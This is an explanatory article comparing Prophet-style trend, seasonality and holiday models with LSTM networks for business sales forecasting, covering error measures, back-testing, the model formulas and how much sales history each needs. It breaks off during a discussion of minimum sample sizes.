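# LSTMs and decomposable forecasting models in business planning: accuracy, trust, training cost and data needs

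## What planners need from a forecast, and the claim about LSTMs

Companies forecast sales, orders or workload from past records to decide how much to make, buy and store, and how many staff they need. Many use a decomposable model, which adds or multiplies named parts, usually a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects. The best-known example is Prophet, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2017. An alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a time series one step at a time and learns what to remember from earlier steps.

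According to a common explanation, an LSTM can be about as accurate as a decomposable model, but companies reject it because planners cannot see why it predicts what it does, it takes longer to train, and it needs more history than the companies have. Pillai and Nazir (2025), in *DemandLens*, gave all three reasons for keeping Prophet at a mattress brand, although their LSTM came within 1–2% of Prophet's error on one product. The claims about accuracy, trust, training time and data needs each require a different kind of evidence.

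Judging a forecasting method's accuracy means comparing its errors with those of other methods, including simple ones, on the same series and dates. A result on one product is weak evidence. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) complained that earlier studies claiming success for machine learning often used only a few series or even one, looked only a short way ahead, and left out benchmark methods. Their own test used 1,045 monthly series and forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Tests of that size provide stronger evidence than a case report, though a case report may be closer to a particular company's problem.

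The complaint about trust is that an LSTM is a black box, meaning that users can't interpret and check its internal quantities. A planner can look up the December effect in a decomposable forecaster and compare it with what she remembers of past Decembers, but an LSTM has no such number. This difference follows from the design of the two models. Whether it changes how far people trust a forecast, or how well they use it, has to be tested through experiments with people and records of when planners override a model. Distrust is also not limited to neural networks. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, the paper that introduced Prophet, named building trust in large numbers of forecasts as one of the difficulties they had met in practice.

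Planners need measured training times, because a ratio alone can mislead. If one model takes 5 seconds to fit and another takes 50, the difference hardly matters for a monthly forecast of one product. For 10,000 products fitted one after another, the faster model takes about 14 hours and the slower one nearly six days. Taylor and Letham found computation a relatively easy problem because the fits can run in parallel, but they worked at Facebook, which had more spare machines than a mattress brand would have.

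The useful tests of data needs are those in which researchers vary the length of the sales history and measure how the forecast error changes. How much data an LSTM needs may also depend on whether the company trains it on one product's sales or on all of its products together.

### Who uses the forecast

Several departments plan from the same forecast. Many companies agree on it in a monthly routine called sales and operations planning, which the textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* describes in five steps. Representatives of each department first share information and agree on common assumptions. They then set promotions and prices and agree on a "consensus forecast", from which sales derives its targets. Operations then uses the forecast to plan inventory, production, capacity and purchasing. Senior managers can adjust the outcome at a preliminary meeting, where finance sometimes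 holds a veto, and top management approves the plans at a final one. The model's original forecast may change more than once during this process. Finance also needs the figures for cash flow and for what it tells investors, and human resources needs them for staffing.

The departments also need forecasts with different horizons, meaning how far ahead they look. Companies in the mattress trade told Pillai and Nazir that manufacturing typically needs 90 days to plan capacity, purchasing prefers 60 days for raw materials, and logistics works with 30 days for warehousing and shipping. At Facebook, Taylor and Letham usually forecast 30, 90, 180 or 365 days ahead. A study that tests only next-day forecasts is therefore of limited use to a factory choosing a model.

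People argue over the forecast partly because their pay depends on it. *Sales and operations planning* gives several examples. A sales manager whose target follows from the forecast has a reason to push it down, since a lower target is easier to meet. But the manager may also push it up, because a high forecast leads operations to hold more stock, and having products in stock helps earn sales bonuses. Companies often reward operations managers for low costs, so they gain from a low forecast and a small inventory. Departments also use different units. Finance uses revenue, marketing may use market share, and operations needs the number of items. According to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, there is also a risk that a department that distrusts the central forecast can make its own.

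A model with visible parts is appealing in such meetings because someone who must defend a high figure for November can point to the trend and the holiday effect, and a colleague who disagrees can say which of the two looks wrong. The chapter recommends that everyone involved know the data, software and algorithms behind the forecast, and that the company write down its assumptions. Some of the arguments would continue under any model, though, because explaining a forecast does not remove the incentives that bonuses create.

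A 2009 study by Rogelio Oliva and Noel Watson, described in the chapter, suggests how much the way a company organises its forecasting can matter. Three departments at an electronics manufacturer each made their own forecast and shared information through spreadsheets and hallway conversations. The company set up a separate forecasting group, gave all departments a common set of assumptions, and averaged their forecasts with weights based on past accuracy. It then allowed revisions only with data to support them. Accuracy, measured as 100% minus the average percentage error, rose from 50% to almost 90%. This was one company that changed several things at once, so the case cannot show which change raised accuracy, but the improvement is far larger than the usual gap between two competent models.

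### What counts as a short series

Three years of monthly sales give 36 data points, with three observations of each calendar month. If a model estimates the December effect as the average of three Decembers, one unusual December shifts the estimate by a third of its deviation from normal. Daily sales over the same period give about 1,095 data points, including about 156 Mondays, so they provide much more information about the weekly cycle. They add little about the yearly cycle because they still cover only three Christmases.

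So the number of rows in the spreadsheet is a poor guide to how much a model can learn. Taylor and Letham treat the daily count of events that users created on Facebook as typical of business data. It has weekly and yearly cycles, a dip around Christmas and New Year, outliers, and a change of trend late in the record. Such a series repeats the weekly pattern many times, but it contains the yearly dip only once a year and may contain only one change of trend of a given kind.

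There is no fixed minimum length for the data series used in a forecast. In Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series*, the statistician Rob Hyndman explained that a model needs more data when it has more parameters to estimate and when the data are noisier. He added that short series are a more common problem in business than long ones. For exponential smoothing, a standard seasonal method, *Know your time series*, from the same textbook as the planning chapter, gives a minimum of 17 months of monthly data or nine quarters of quarterly data, and more if the series is noisy. A company with three years of records exceeds that minimum. An LSTM usually has many more parameters, which is the basis of the objection about data.

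The objection changes if the company pools its products. A local model is fitted to a single series, so a company with 500 products needs 500 of them. A global model is a single model trained on many series together. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that a global model still reads only one product's past when it forecasts that product, but it has learned its parameters from all of them. With 500 products and three years of monthly sales, it learns from 18,000 points instead of 36. Pooling has a limit, though, because all 500 series cover the same three Christmases, and if one of those fell in a lockdown, it did so for every product.

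### Simple methods as a yardstick

A low error can mean that the model is good or that the series is easy to predict, and planners can distinguish the two only by comparing the model with a simple forecast. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can beat it, except by luck, on a pure random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. For sales with a yearly pattern, the natural baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season, so the forecast for next December is last December's sales.

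Two families of statistical models are stronger baselines. One is ETS (error, trend and seasonal), a family of exponential smoothing models that track a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern as these change over time (OTexts, *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*). Each new observation updates the estimates, and the weight of older observations shrinks exponentially with age.

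ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts a series from a weighted sum of its past values and past forecast errors. According to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, the method handles trend and seasonality by first replacing the values with differences between them, such as this December's sales minus last December's.

ARIMA is a more general family of models than exponential smoothing, but it regularly performs worse in large forecasting competitions, according to the planning textbook's chapter on *ARIMA models*. A model that can represent more patterns does not necessarily forecast better, and an LSTM can represent more patterns than either family.

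### Three ways to measure error

Suppose a product sold 100 units in one month and 50 in the next, and the forecasts were 90 and 60. Both forecasts missed by 10 units. The three measures that recur in the forecasting literature give different numbers for these misses.

| Measure | What it divides each error by | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) | The actual value | 10/100 and 10/50, average 15% |
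| sMAPE (symmetric MAPE) | The mean of actual and forecast | 10/95 and 10/55, average 14.4% |
| MASE (mean absolute scaled error) | The average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data, here 20 units | 10/20 and 10/20, average 0.5 |

The 20 units in the last row mean that monthly sales in the training data differed by an average of 20 units from sales in the same month a year earlier. With 36 months of training data, the average covers 24 differences, since the first year has no earlier year for comparison. A MASE below 1 means that the model's average error is smaller than this benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues use this seasonal version. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) first proposed MASE and scaled errors by those of the ordinary naive forecast, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

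Taylor and Letham prefer MAPE because it is easy to interpret, and people in a planning meeting will understand "15% off" at once. But it has serious faults. If a product sells nothing in some month, MAPE requires dividing by zero. Hyndman and Koehler showed that ordinary business data, such as monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, contain such zeros.

MAPE also favors forecasts that are too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. The lower forecast scores better because the same miss is a larger percentage of a small actual value. For example, forecasting 3.5 and rolling a 1 produces an error of 250%. In a warehouse, a demand forecast that was too low in this way would leave it short of stock.

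The symmetric version only partly fixes this. When the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 an error of 9.5%, so it now penalizes low forecasts slightly more than high ones. When the actual value is zero, every positive forecast has an error of 200%, whether it was for one unit or a thousand. MASE can handle zeros, but it is harder to explain to a sales director and works poorly for slow-selling items. If a product sells nothing in most weeks, forecasting zero every week gives the smallest average absolute error but doesn't help anyone decide how many to stock.

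Even a sound error measure does not show how much an improvement in accuracy is worth to a company. *Error measures* gives the example of production planning, where a more accurate forecast gains the company nothing if logistical constraints lead to the same plan either way. A small difference in MAPE between an LSTM and a decomposable forecaster may therefore have no effect on what the factory does, whichever model has the lower error.

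### Testing on past dates

An analyst can estimate how well a model will perform by fitting it to the data available at some past date, forecasting over the horizon and comparing the forecast with what happened. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats this from successively later dates. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) describes two versions, one in which the training data grows as the date advances and one in which its length stays fixed. Most practitioners let the data grow, especially with short series, to avoid discarding history. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends test periods as long as the horizon the company will use.

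Hewamalage and colleagues warn that information from the future can leak into the model because each test period later joins the training data. For example, the analyst might compute seasonal averages from the whole record before starting the tests. Starting dates that lie close together also produce nearly the same errors, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent tests would. Taylor and Letham generally space theirs half a forecast horizon apart, which is every 45 days for a 90-day forecast.

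For a company with 36 months of sales and a three-month horizon, an analyst might train on the first 24 months, test on the next three, and then move forward a month at a time. That gives ten overlapping tests, all within the third year, so the company can test each model on only one Christmas.

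## How a trend, seasonality and holiday model makes a forecast

Prophet fits a curve to past sales and extends it along the calendar. Taylor and Letham write the model as a sum:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is sales on date t, g(t) is the trend, s(t) covers the weekly and yearly cycles, and h(t) is the effect of a holiday. The last term, ε(t), is random error, which is assumed to follow a normal distribution. The date is the only input, so once an analyst has fitted the curve, they can forecast a future day by adding up the terms. A company can add other inputs, such as prices, but Facebook's *Saving models*, a page of the software's documentation, warns that this works only when the company can be confident of their future values.

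### The trend

By default, the trend is a line with bends in it. It starts at a level m with a slope k, and the slope can change at dates known as changepoints:

g(t) = m + k·t + the sum of δⱼ·(t − sⱼ) over all changepoints sⱼ before t

Each δⱼ is the change in slope at changepoint sⱼ. The formula multiplies δⱼ by the time since the changepoint, so the trend line stays continuous when its slope changes. If a company loses a large customer overnight, the trend can only approximate the drop with a steep slope between two changepoints.

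An analyst can enter the changepoints by hand, for instance the dates of product launches. Otherwise, Prophet spreads 25 candidate dates evenly over the first 80% of the record, according to Facebook's *Trend changepoints*. With three years of daily sales, the candidates are about 35 days apart, and the last is about seven months before the end. Facebook leaves out the final 20% so that there is enough data to estimate the last slope without following brief fluctuations.

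With 25 unrestricted changes of slope, the trend would bend to follow every run of good or bad weeks. Taylor and Letham prevent this with a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data about which parameter values are likely. Their prior for each δⱼ is a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and density proportional to exp(−|δⱼ|/τ). It penalizes each bend in proportion to its size, so the fitted trend has a few clear bends and the other changes of slope stay close to zero. A smaller τ makes the penalty heavier, and as τ approaches zero the trend becomes a straight line.

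The default τ is 0.05. Prophet rescales the data before fitting so that the highest sales figure and the length of the record both equal 1. For a product that peaked at 2,000 units a day during a three-year record, a slope change of 0.05 would raise or lower daily sales by 100 units by the end of another three years.

A straight line has no upper limit, but many markets do. For these, Taylor and Letham offer a saturating trend, the logistic curve:

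g(t) = C(t) / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

C(t) is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and m is now the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling, if the ceiling is constant. The growth rate can change at changepoints, as in the linear version, and the ceiling can also change over time. At Facebook, the ceiling for the number of users in a region might be the number of people there with internet access. The analyst has to supply the ceiling because the model does not estimate it. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026), which rebuilds Prophet in other software, lists a flat trend as the remaining option.

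### Seasons and holidays

Taylor and Letham build each seasonal cycle from sine and cosine waves, a method known as a Fourier series:

s(t) = the sum, for n from 1 to N, of aₙ·cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ·sin(2πnt/P)

P is the length of the cycle in days, 7 for the week and 365.25 for the year. The nth pair of waves completes n oscillations per cycle. Fitting the cycle means finding the heights aₙ and bₙ of the waves in each pair. Taylor and Letham found that three pairs for the week and ten for the year work well for most problems.

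Three pairs have six coefficients, which is exactly enough to give each day of the week its own effect, because the seven effects average zero and the trend sets the overall level. The yearly curve is less flexible because its fastest wave repeats every 36.5 days, so it can follow a gradual rise towards Christmas but not a one-day spike. Adding pairs would let the curve follow sharper changes, but would also make it more likely to fit noise.

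The seasonal coefficients have a normal prior centered on zero, which pulls them towards smaller values. *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), the manual for the R version, gives the prior's default scale as 10. On the rescaled data, a coefficient of 10 would mean a seasonal swing ten times as large as the highest sales on record, so the default hardly restrains the seasonal curve. An analyst with a short or noisy record may need to lower the scale.

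The seasonal effect can be a fixed number of units or a percentage of the trend. In the additive version, December might add 300 units a day whether the trend is 1,000 or 2,000. In the multiplicative version, it would add 30%, which is 300 units when the trend is 1,000 and 600 when it is 2,000. The additive version is the default, although a growing company's Christmas peak will often grow with the company.

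Holidays need their own term because many of them change date from year to year. Black Friday can fall on any date from November 23 to 29, and a smooth yearly curve would spread its effect over several weeks. The analyst gives Prophet a list of past and future dates for each holiday, and the model estimates one number per holiday, κ, which it adds only on those dates. These effects also have a normal prior. Taylor and Letham treat each day around a holiday as another holiday with its own effect. Silverkite, the decomposable model in LinkedIn's forecasting software, does the same. LinkedIn's *Holidays and Events* states the underlying assumption that an event has a similar effect each time it occurs.

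### Fitting the curve

Prophet estimates all the terms together. In its default mode it looks for the single most probable set of parameters given the data and the priors, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. Apart from some terms for the starting level, the starting slope and the noise, this means making the following total as small as possible:

Σ(actual − fitted)² / 2σ² + Σ|δ| / τ + Σ(seasonal coefficients)² / 2σₛ² + Σκ² / 2ν²

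The first sum measures how far the curve misses past sales, with σ as the noise level. The others penalize bends in the trend, seasonal swings and holiday effects, and τ, σₛ and ν set how heavy those penalties are. Prophet starts with a straight line through the first and last observations and sets every other effect to zero. It then improves the fit step by step with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that chooses each step using the slope of the total and a short record of recent steps. Fitting is quick enough for an analyst to try several versions of the model in one sitting.

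For daily data, Facebook's documentation shows a model with 54 parameters: a starting slope and level, 25 slope changes, 26 seasonal coefficients and a noise level. Adding ten one-day holidays makes 64, and adding separate effects for the day before and the day after each holiday makes 84. Three years of daily sales provide about 1,100 values, which is ample for that number of parameters.

For monthly data, the default model has 48 parameters even without the weekly cycle, more than the 36 observations in three years of sales. Many different curves then fit the record equally well, and the priors largely determine which one Prophet returns. A low parameter count therefore cannot fully explain why Prophet can work with a short history. Prophet also relies heavily on the fixed form of each term and on penalties that keep an effect near zero unless the data support it.

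### One Black Friday, worked through

The figures in this example are invented. An online shop has 1,100 days of orders, ending in late January, and wants a forecast for Black Friday, 300 days later. The fitted trend starts at 480 orders a day and grows by 0.2 a day until a changepoint on day 600, when it reaches 600. After that it grows by 0.5 a day, reaching 850 on the last day of the record and 1,000 on Black Friday.

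The model then adds 60 orders because it is a Friday, 140 because it is late November, and 500 for Black Friday itself, bringing the forecast to 1,700.

An analyst looks at the plot and disagrees with the changepoint. She remembers that growth sped up when the shop started selling through a marketplace on day 800, so she enters that date and fits the model again. The trend now grows by 0.2 a day until day 800, when it stands at 640. It then has to grow by 0.7 a day to reach the same 850 by the end of the record, and at that rate it reaches 1,060 by Black Friday.

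| Part of the forecast | Changepoint on day 600 | Changepoint on day 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Friday | +60 | +60 |
| Late November | +140 | +140 |
| Black Friday | +500 | +500 |
| Total orders | 1,700 | 1,760 |

In a real refit, the other parts would also shift a little. The two versions have the same trend level on the last day of the record but differ by 60 orders 300 days later. The analyst has changed the forecast by correcting a date, which a colleague can check. The 500 is based on only the three Black Fridays in the record.

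### What the model gains on a short record

A company that uses Prophet specifies the seasonal cycles and holiday dates in advance, such as a seven-day cycle and the date of next year's Thanksgiving. The model then only has to estimate how large their effects are from past sales. A model without this structure also has to find the cycles in the data, which is hard when the sales history is short.

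Taylor and Letham illustrate the advantage with the daily count of events created on Facebook. They made forecasts from three past dates with automatic versions of ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the seasonal naive method and TBATS, an exponential smoothing model that handles several cycles at once. All four overreacted to the dip at the end of the year because they did not model the yearly cycle adequately, while Prophet did not overreact to the first year's dip. Taylor and Letham chose this single series to show the features they designed Prophet to handle. They also mention that ARIMA can include seasonal inputs, though fitting then takes much longer and requires more expertise. The example therefore supports including calendar effects in a model, but Prophet is not the only model that allows this.

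Because the model fits a curve to dates, the observations also do not have to be evenly spaced. An analyst can delete a week when the product was out of stock and fit the rest without filling in the missing values. Taylor and Letham point out that with ARIMA she would have to interpolate them.

Estimates of how much history Prophet needs vary. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Prophet*, the post that announced the software, recommended at least a few months of hourly, daily or weekly data, and preferably a year. Žunić, Korjenić and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Facebook's Prophet Algorithm for Successful Sales Forecasting*, used it on monthly sales at one of the largest retailers in Bosnia and Herzegovina and concluded that it needs at least 24 months to estimate trend and seasonality reliably. They required 39 months to state how accurate a product's forecasts were, adding 12 months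 for repeated tests and three for the last quarterly forecast. For products with a record between those lengths, such as three years, they recommended using the forecasts only with a person checking them.

### What the model leaves out

Prophet does not directly adjust its forecast for how far the latest sales were from its fitted curve. Suppose sales today are 100 units above the curve and 80% of any deviation usually carries over to the next day. A model with a term for this would forecast sales 80 units above the curve tomorrow, about 11 in ten days and almost none in 30. Prophet would forecast sales on the curve from tomorrow. If the deviation is temporary, this omission matters a lot for planning tomorrow's staffing but very little for planning factory production 90 days ahead. If the extra sales are permanent because a competitor has closed, Prophet will forecast too low at every horizon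 until later data change its fitted trend.

Taylor and Letham describe their method as curve fitting and concede that it gives up "important inferential advantages" of models such as ARIMA. In exchange, they wanted flexibility, speed and parameters that an analyst could understand. Meta's *NeuralProphet* describes a successor that adds the missing autoregression term, because in most forecasting problems the near future depends on the current state. Its example is a jump in server load, which may last for some time and should appear in the next forecasts.

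The trend is less reliable at longer horizons because Prophet extends the last slope in a straight line. In the Black Friday example, using a slope of 0.7 orders a day instead of 0.5 raises the forecast by 60 orders after 300 days and would raise it by 120 after 600. Prophet is also slow to update the last slope. In Taylor and Letham's third Facebook forecast, the model missed a recent change of trend until they added three more months of data. A planner would have had a wrong forecast for much of that time.

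Sometimes the trend should be flat. Facebook's documentation compares two models that predict the count at one pedestrian sensor from the count at a nearby one. The model with linear growth predicted too many pedestrians, by a growing margin, and using a flat trend instead reduced the error considerably.

Prophet gives a range around its forecast. It simulates many possible futures, assuming that the trend's slope will change as often, and by as much on average, as it did in the past. Taylor and Letham call this assumption "fairly strong" and do not expect the ranges to contain the true value exactly as often as intended. A company that has grown steadily for three years will get a narrow range, even if its market is about to change.

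The model has trouble estimating the yearly cycle from a very short record. Taylor and Letham report that it slightly overfitted the yearly pattern in the first of the three Facebook forecasts, when it had one year of data. If a supplier failed in June and sales dropped, the model can forecast a similar drop for the next June, because a single year of data cannot show whether the drop was seasonal. The weak default prior does little to prevent this. One year of data also cannot show whether sales rose in the autumn because the company was growing or because they rise every autumn. A second year helps to separate growth from the yearly pattern.

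Seasonal effects also stay fixed from year to year, apart from growing with the trend in the multiplicative version. If customers gradually move their Christmas shopping from December to November, Prophet will average the old habit with the new one.

### Older and related models

Adding up trend, season and other parts is a much older idea than Prophet. Taylor and Letham take their equation from a 1990 paper by Andrew Harvey and Simon Peters on structural time series models. In those models, as in exponential smoothing, the level, slope and seasonal pattern can drift over time. Both kinds of model therefore respond to recent errors, and a company can use them to see the separate components of a forecast without accepting Prophet's fixed curve.

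Prophet is similar to the generalized additive models that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described in 1987. These are regressions in which each input can have a curved effect and the effects add up. Prophet uses time as the input and gives it several curved effects, which makes it easy to add another cycle or event.

Facebook says it has no plans to develop the Prophet model further and refers readers who want state-of-the-art accuracy to other libraries. The software is still maintained, and its Python Package Index page, Facebook's *Prophet*, lists version 1.5.0, from October 2026.

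### What analysts can change, and whether it helps

Taylor and Letham expected the model to need correction and designed a routine for it, which they call "analyst-in-the-loop". The software runs a rolling-origin evaluation of Prophet and some simple baselines and flags the series with the worst problems for an analyst, who inspects the plots, changes the settings and runs the forecast again. The pattern of errors suggests what to change:

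- If Prophet does much worse than the baselines, the trend or seasonality may have the wrong form.
- If every method misses badly on the same date, that date is probably an outlier, and the analyst can delete it.
- If the error rises sharply from one starting date to the next, the business itself may have changed, and a new changepoint may help.

The analyst can adjust four kinds of setting without knowing how the fitting works. She can enter a market's capacity as the ceiling for a saturating trend, enter the dates on which she knows that growth changed, choose the holidays and cycles, and adjust the smoothing parameters, which control how easily the trend bends and how strongly past seasonal and holiday effects carry into the forecast. These settings leave a record because they are part of a script that a colleague can read and run again, whereas a planner who overwrites 1,700 with 1,760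 in a spreadsheet leaves no explanation of the change. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) counts this record among the model's main merits.

When Prophet appeared in 2017, Taylor and Letham wrote that they had "only anecdotal empirical evidence" that these corrections make forecasts more accurate, and they hoped that others would test this.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people adjusted Prophet's forecasts for a set of products. On average, their changes improved accuracy only for products on which Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing, a basic method with no trend or seasonality. Their changes greatly reduced accuracy only where Prophet had been much more accurate than that method. For one product the forecast was visibly too low, and people corrected it successfully. These results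 support the flagging step in Taylor and Letham's routine, because they suggest that a company should direct its analysts to forecasts that are less accurate than a baseline and discourage them from adjusting the rest.

People may be better at judging a model's structure than its output. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, 2018) reports an experiment with almost 700 participants, some of them professional forecasters. Some chose between models, and others only decided whether a series had a trend and a seasonal pattern. Their selections did at least as well as a standard algorithm's and avoided the worst models more often. Deciding whether a trend exists is similar to what an analyst does when using Prophet, but the participants lacked the inside knowledge, such as the date of a product launch, that Taylor and Letham wanted analysts to contribute.

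Setting the smoothing parameters separately for each product is harder to justify. Taylor and Letham admit that there is probably too little history to choose them by testing on past dates, so the analyst has to judge by eye and can easily pick the setting that best fits the noise. Žunić and colleagues avoided this risk at the Bosnian retailer by using the same settings for every product.

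## How an LSTM makes a forecast, and how much history it needs

An LSTM is a fixed set of formulas with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formulas turn past sales into good predictions of the sales that came next. Unlike Prophet, an LSTM doesn't start with a trend line or a list of holidays.

### Inside the network

Each unit in an LSTM carries a number, called its cell state, from one time step to the next. Three gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old state the unit keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the result it passes on. In the formulas below, x(t) is the input at step t, such as that month's sales, and v(t) is the output of all the units.

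| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | f(t) = sigmoid(W₁x(t) + U₁v(t−1) + b₁) |
| Input gate | i(t) = sigmoid(W₂x(t) + U₂v(t−1) + b₂) |
| Output gate | o(t) = sigmoid(W₃x(t) + U₃v(t−1) + b₃) |
| New content | n(t) = tanh(W₄x(t) + U₄v(t−1) + b₄) |
| Cell state | c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × n(t) |
| Output | v(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t)) |

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Each W, U and b holds weights. The gates, the new content, the state and the output are lists with one entry per unit, and × multiplies them entry by entry. After the last step of the input, a final layer computes the forecast as a weighted sum of the entries in v plus a constant.

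Suppose one unit has a state of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and new content of 0.4. Its new state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. With an output gate of 0.5, the unit passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.92), or about 0.36.

An LSTM whose forget gate stays at 0.9 keeps 28% of a value after 12 steps, so with monthly data it retains some information from a year earlier. With daily data, a year is 365 steps, and keeping even half of a value that long requires a forget gate of about 0.998. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, point out that LSTMs have difficulty learning long patterns without manual tuning.

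Each entry of v lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast also has a ceiling, which depends on the weights in the final layer. A growing company's sales can exceed that ceiling, which is one reason to rescale the sales or remove the trend before training.

Suppose an LSTM has h units and d inputs at each step. Each of the first four rows in the table has h × d weights for the input, h × h for the previous output and h constants, so the total is 4h(h + d + 1). Not counting the final layer, an LSTM with one input has 4,352 weights if it has 32 units and 66,560 if it has 128. Prophet's model for daily data had 54 parameters.

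### Turning a sales record into training examples

To train the network, an analyst cuts the sales record into windows, each paired with a target to predict. If the network reads 12 months and forecasts one, the first example uses months 1 to 12 to predict month 13, the next uses months 2 to 13 to predict month 14, and so on. A record of 36 months gives 24 examples, but neighboring windows share 11 of their 12 months. Because the first year serves only as input, just two of the 24 targets are Decembers.

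The software starts with random weights, forecasts each target, measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over many passes through the examples. Makridakis and colleagues used 500 for their LSTM. They also ran every network ten times and averaged the errors, because two runs on the same sales data can give different forecasts when the starting weights are random.

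Planners usually need forecasts beyond the next month, and a network can produce them in several ways. In recursive forecasting, the network forecasts one month, adds that forecast to its input as if it were actual sales, and forecasts the next month. Any error in the forecast becomes part of the input. If a network reads 30 days of sales and forecasts the next 90 this way, its last 60 forecasts are based entirely on earlier forecasts.

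In direct forecasting, one network produces the whole horizon at once. This avoids feeding errors back in, but each example now needs a longer stretch of known sales for its target, which leaves fewer of them. For a 36-month record, the numbers are:

| Months the network reads | Months it forecasts at once | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 24 |
| 12 | 3 | 22 |
| 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 24 | 1 | 12 |
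| 24 | 12 | 1 |

A company can also train a separate network for each month ahead. Makridakis and colleagues compared all three approaches on 18-month forecasts, using a simple neural network without memory on their 1,045 monthly series. On these short series, the two more complex approaches were less accurate than the recursive one, which had an average sMAPE of 12.3%. Separate networks averaged 12.8% and the direct version 13.5%.

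### When the window leaves out last year

A network for daily sales may take only the last 30 to 90 days as input. On November 1, a 90-day window reaches back to early August, so it contains no sales from last year's Black Friday or Christmas. The network cannot learn the yearly cycle from that input, however well the analyst trains it. The analyst has to account for the cycle by using a longer window, adding calendar inputs, or seasonally adjusting the data beforehand.

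An experiment by Montero-Manso and Hyndman shows how much the length of the window can matter. They fitted a single linear formula to 617 monthly series, adding more past months as inputs each time. The forecasts stopped improving at around ten months, but the error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13. With 13 months, a model has both the same month last year and the month before it, so it can apply last year's change to this year's level. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute the drop in error to the mix of seasonal and non-seasonal series. They say the formula gave too much weight to seasonality with 12 months, but could fit both kinds of series with more.

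A longer window leaves fewer targets, though. With a 365-day window, a three-year daily record has 730 targets, which include only two Christmases. The network also has to carry information through 365 steps.

An analyst can use a shorter window by giving the network the month or week of the year along with each sales figure. The network can then learn that December sales differ from those of other months. With one product and three years of sales, it still has only two or three Decembers to learn from, and it has no built-in rule that a December effect should repeat.

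The alternative is to estimate the seasonal pattern with a standard method, remove it, train the network on what remains and add the pattern back to the forecast. Makridakis and colleagues tried this with the simple network, whose inputs covered at most five months and so never included the same month of the previous year. Removing seasonality reduced its sMAPE for the next month from 9.15% to 8.16%. The adjustment also makes the forecast partly decomposable, because planners can inspect the seasonal pattern separately. But Hyndman (2018) explains in *Seasonal decomposition of short time series* that the usual methods need at least two observations for each season, or two full years of data, to distinguish seasonality from noise.

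### Thousands of weights and 36 months

With 4,352 weights and only 24 training examples, the LSTM can overfit, meaning that it reproduces the training data almost perfectly, noise included, and then forecasts badly. But comparing the two numbers exaggerates this risk. Hyndman notes on Hyndsight that ordinary estimation requires more observations than parameters, and that regularization makes it possible to fit a model with fewer, as Prophet does with three years of monthly sales.

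Regularization is any technique that discourages complicated solutions. Analysts can penalize large weights, much as Prophet penalizes bends in its trend. They can also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the forecast cannot depend on just a few of them. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tried both methods in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, with dropout rates of 7% to 13%.

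With early stopping, the analyst sets some examples aside and ends training when the error on those examples stops falling. Training usually begins with small weights and changes them gradually, so a network that stops early is still close to a simple function. The LSTM's structure also helps, because it applies the same 4,352 weights at every time step, so reading 90 days requires no more weights than reading 12.

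Regularization can stop an LSTM from learning noise, but it cannot supply a seasonal pattern that the data are too short to show. If the analyst sets aside 15% of 24 monthly examples for early stopping, that is about four months, and one odd month can determine when training ends. Penalties also affect the two models differently. As the bends in Prophet's trend shrink towards zero, the trend becomes a straight line, and the seasonal cycles keep their fixed lengths. As all the weights in an LSTM shrink towards zero, its forecast becomes a constant with no seasonal pattern.

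In a 2018 test, Makridakis and colleagues found some evidence that even a small LSTM can overfit. They trained a network with only six units (192 weights if it read one value at a time) on each monthly series separately. It fitted the past more closely than all eight statistical methods but forecast the next month less accurately than any of them.

Drawing on experience at Amazon, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) similarly write in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that only models with few free parameters can typically be fitted reliably to a single series. Estimating the range around a forecast is harder still. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, getting good uncertainty estimates from neural networks is an open problem when there are only a few series, as in much forecasting work.

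### Minimum lengths, derived and assumed

For classical seasonal models, statisticians can derive a lower limit on the history needed by counting parameters. *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) does this for exponential smoothing, ARIMA and regression with a separate effect for each month. Its 17-month minimum for exponential smoothing matches a count of 16 parameters (three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting slope and eleven free monthly effects) plus one more observation for measuring error.

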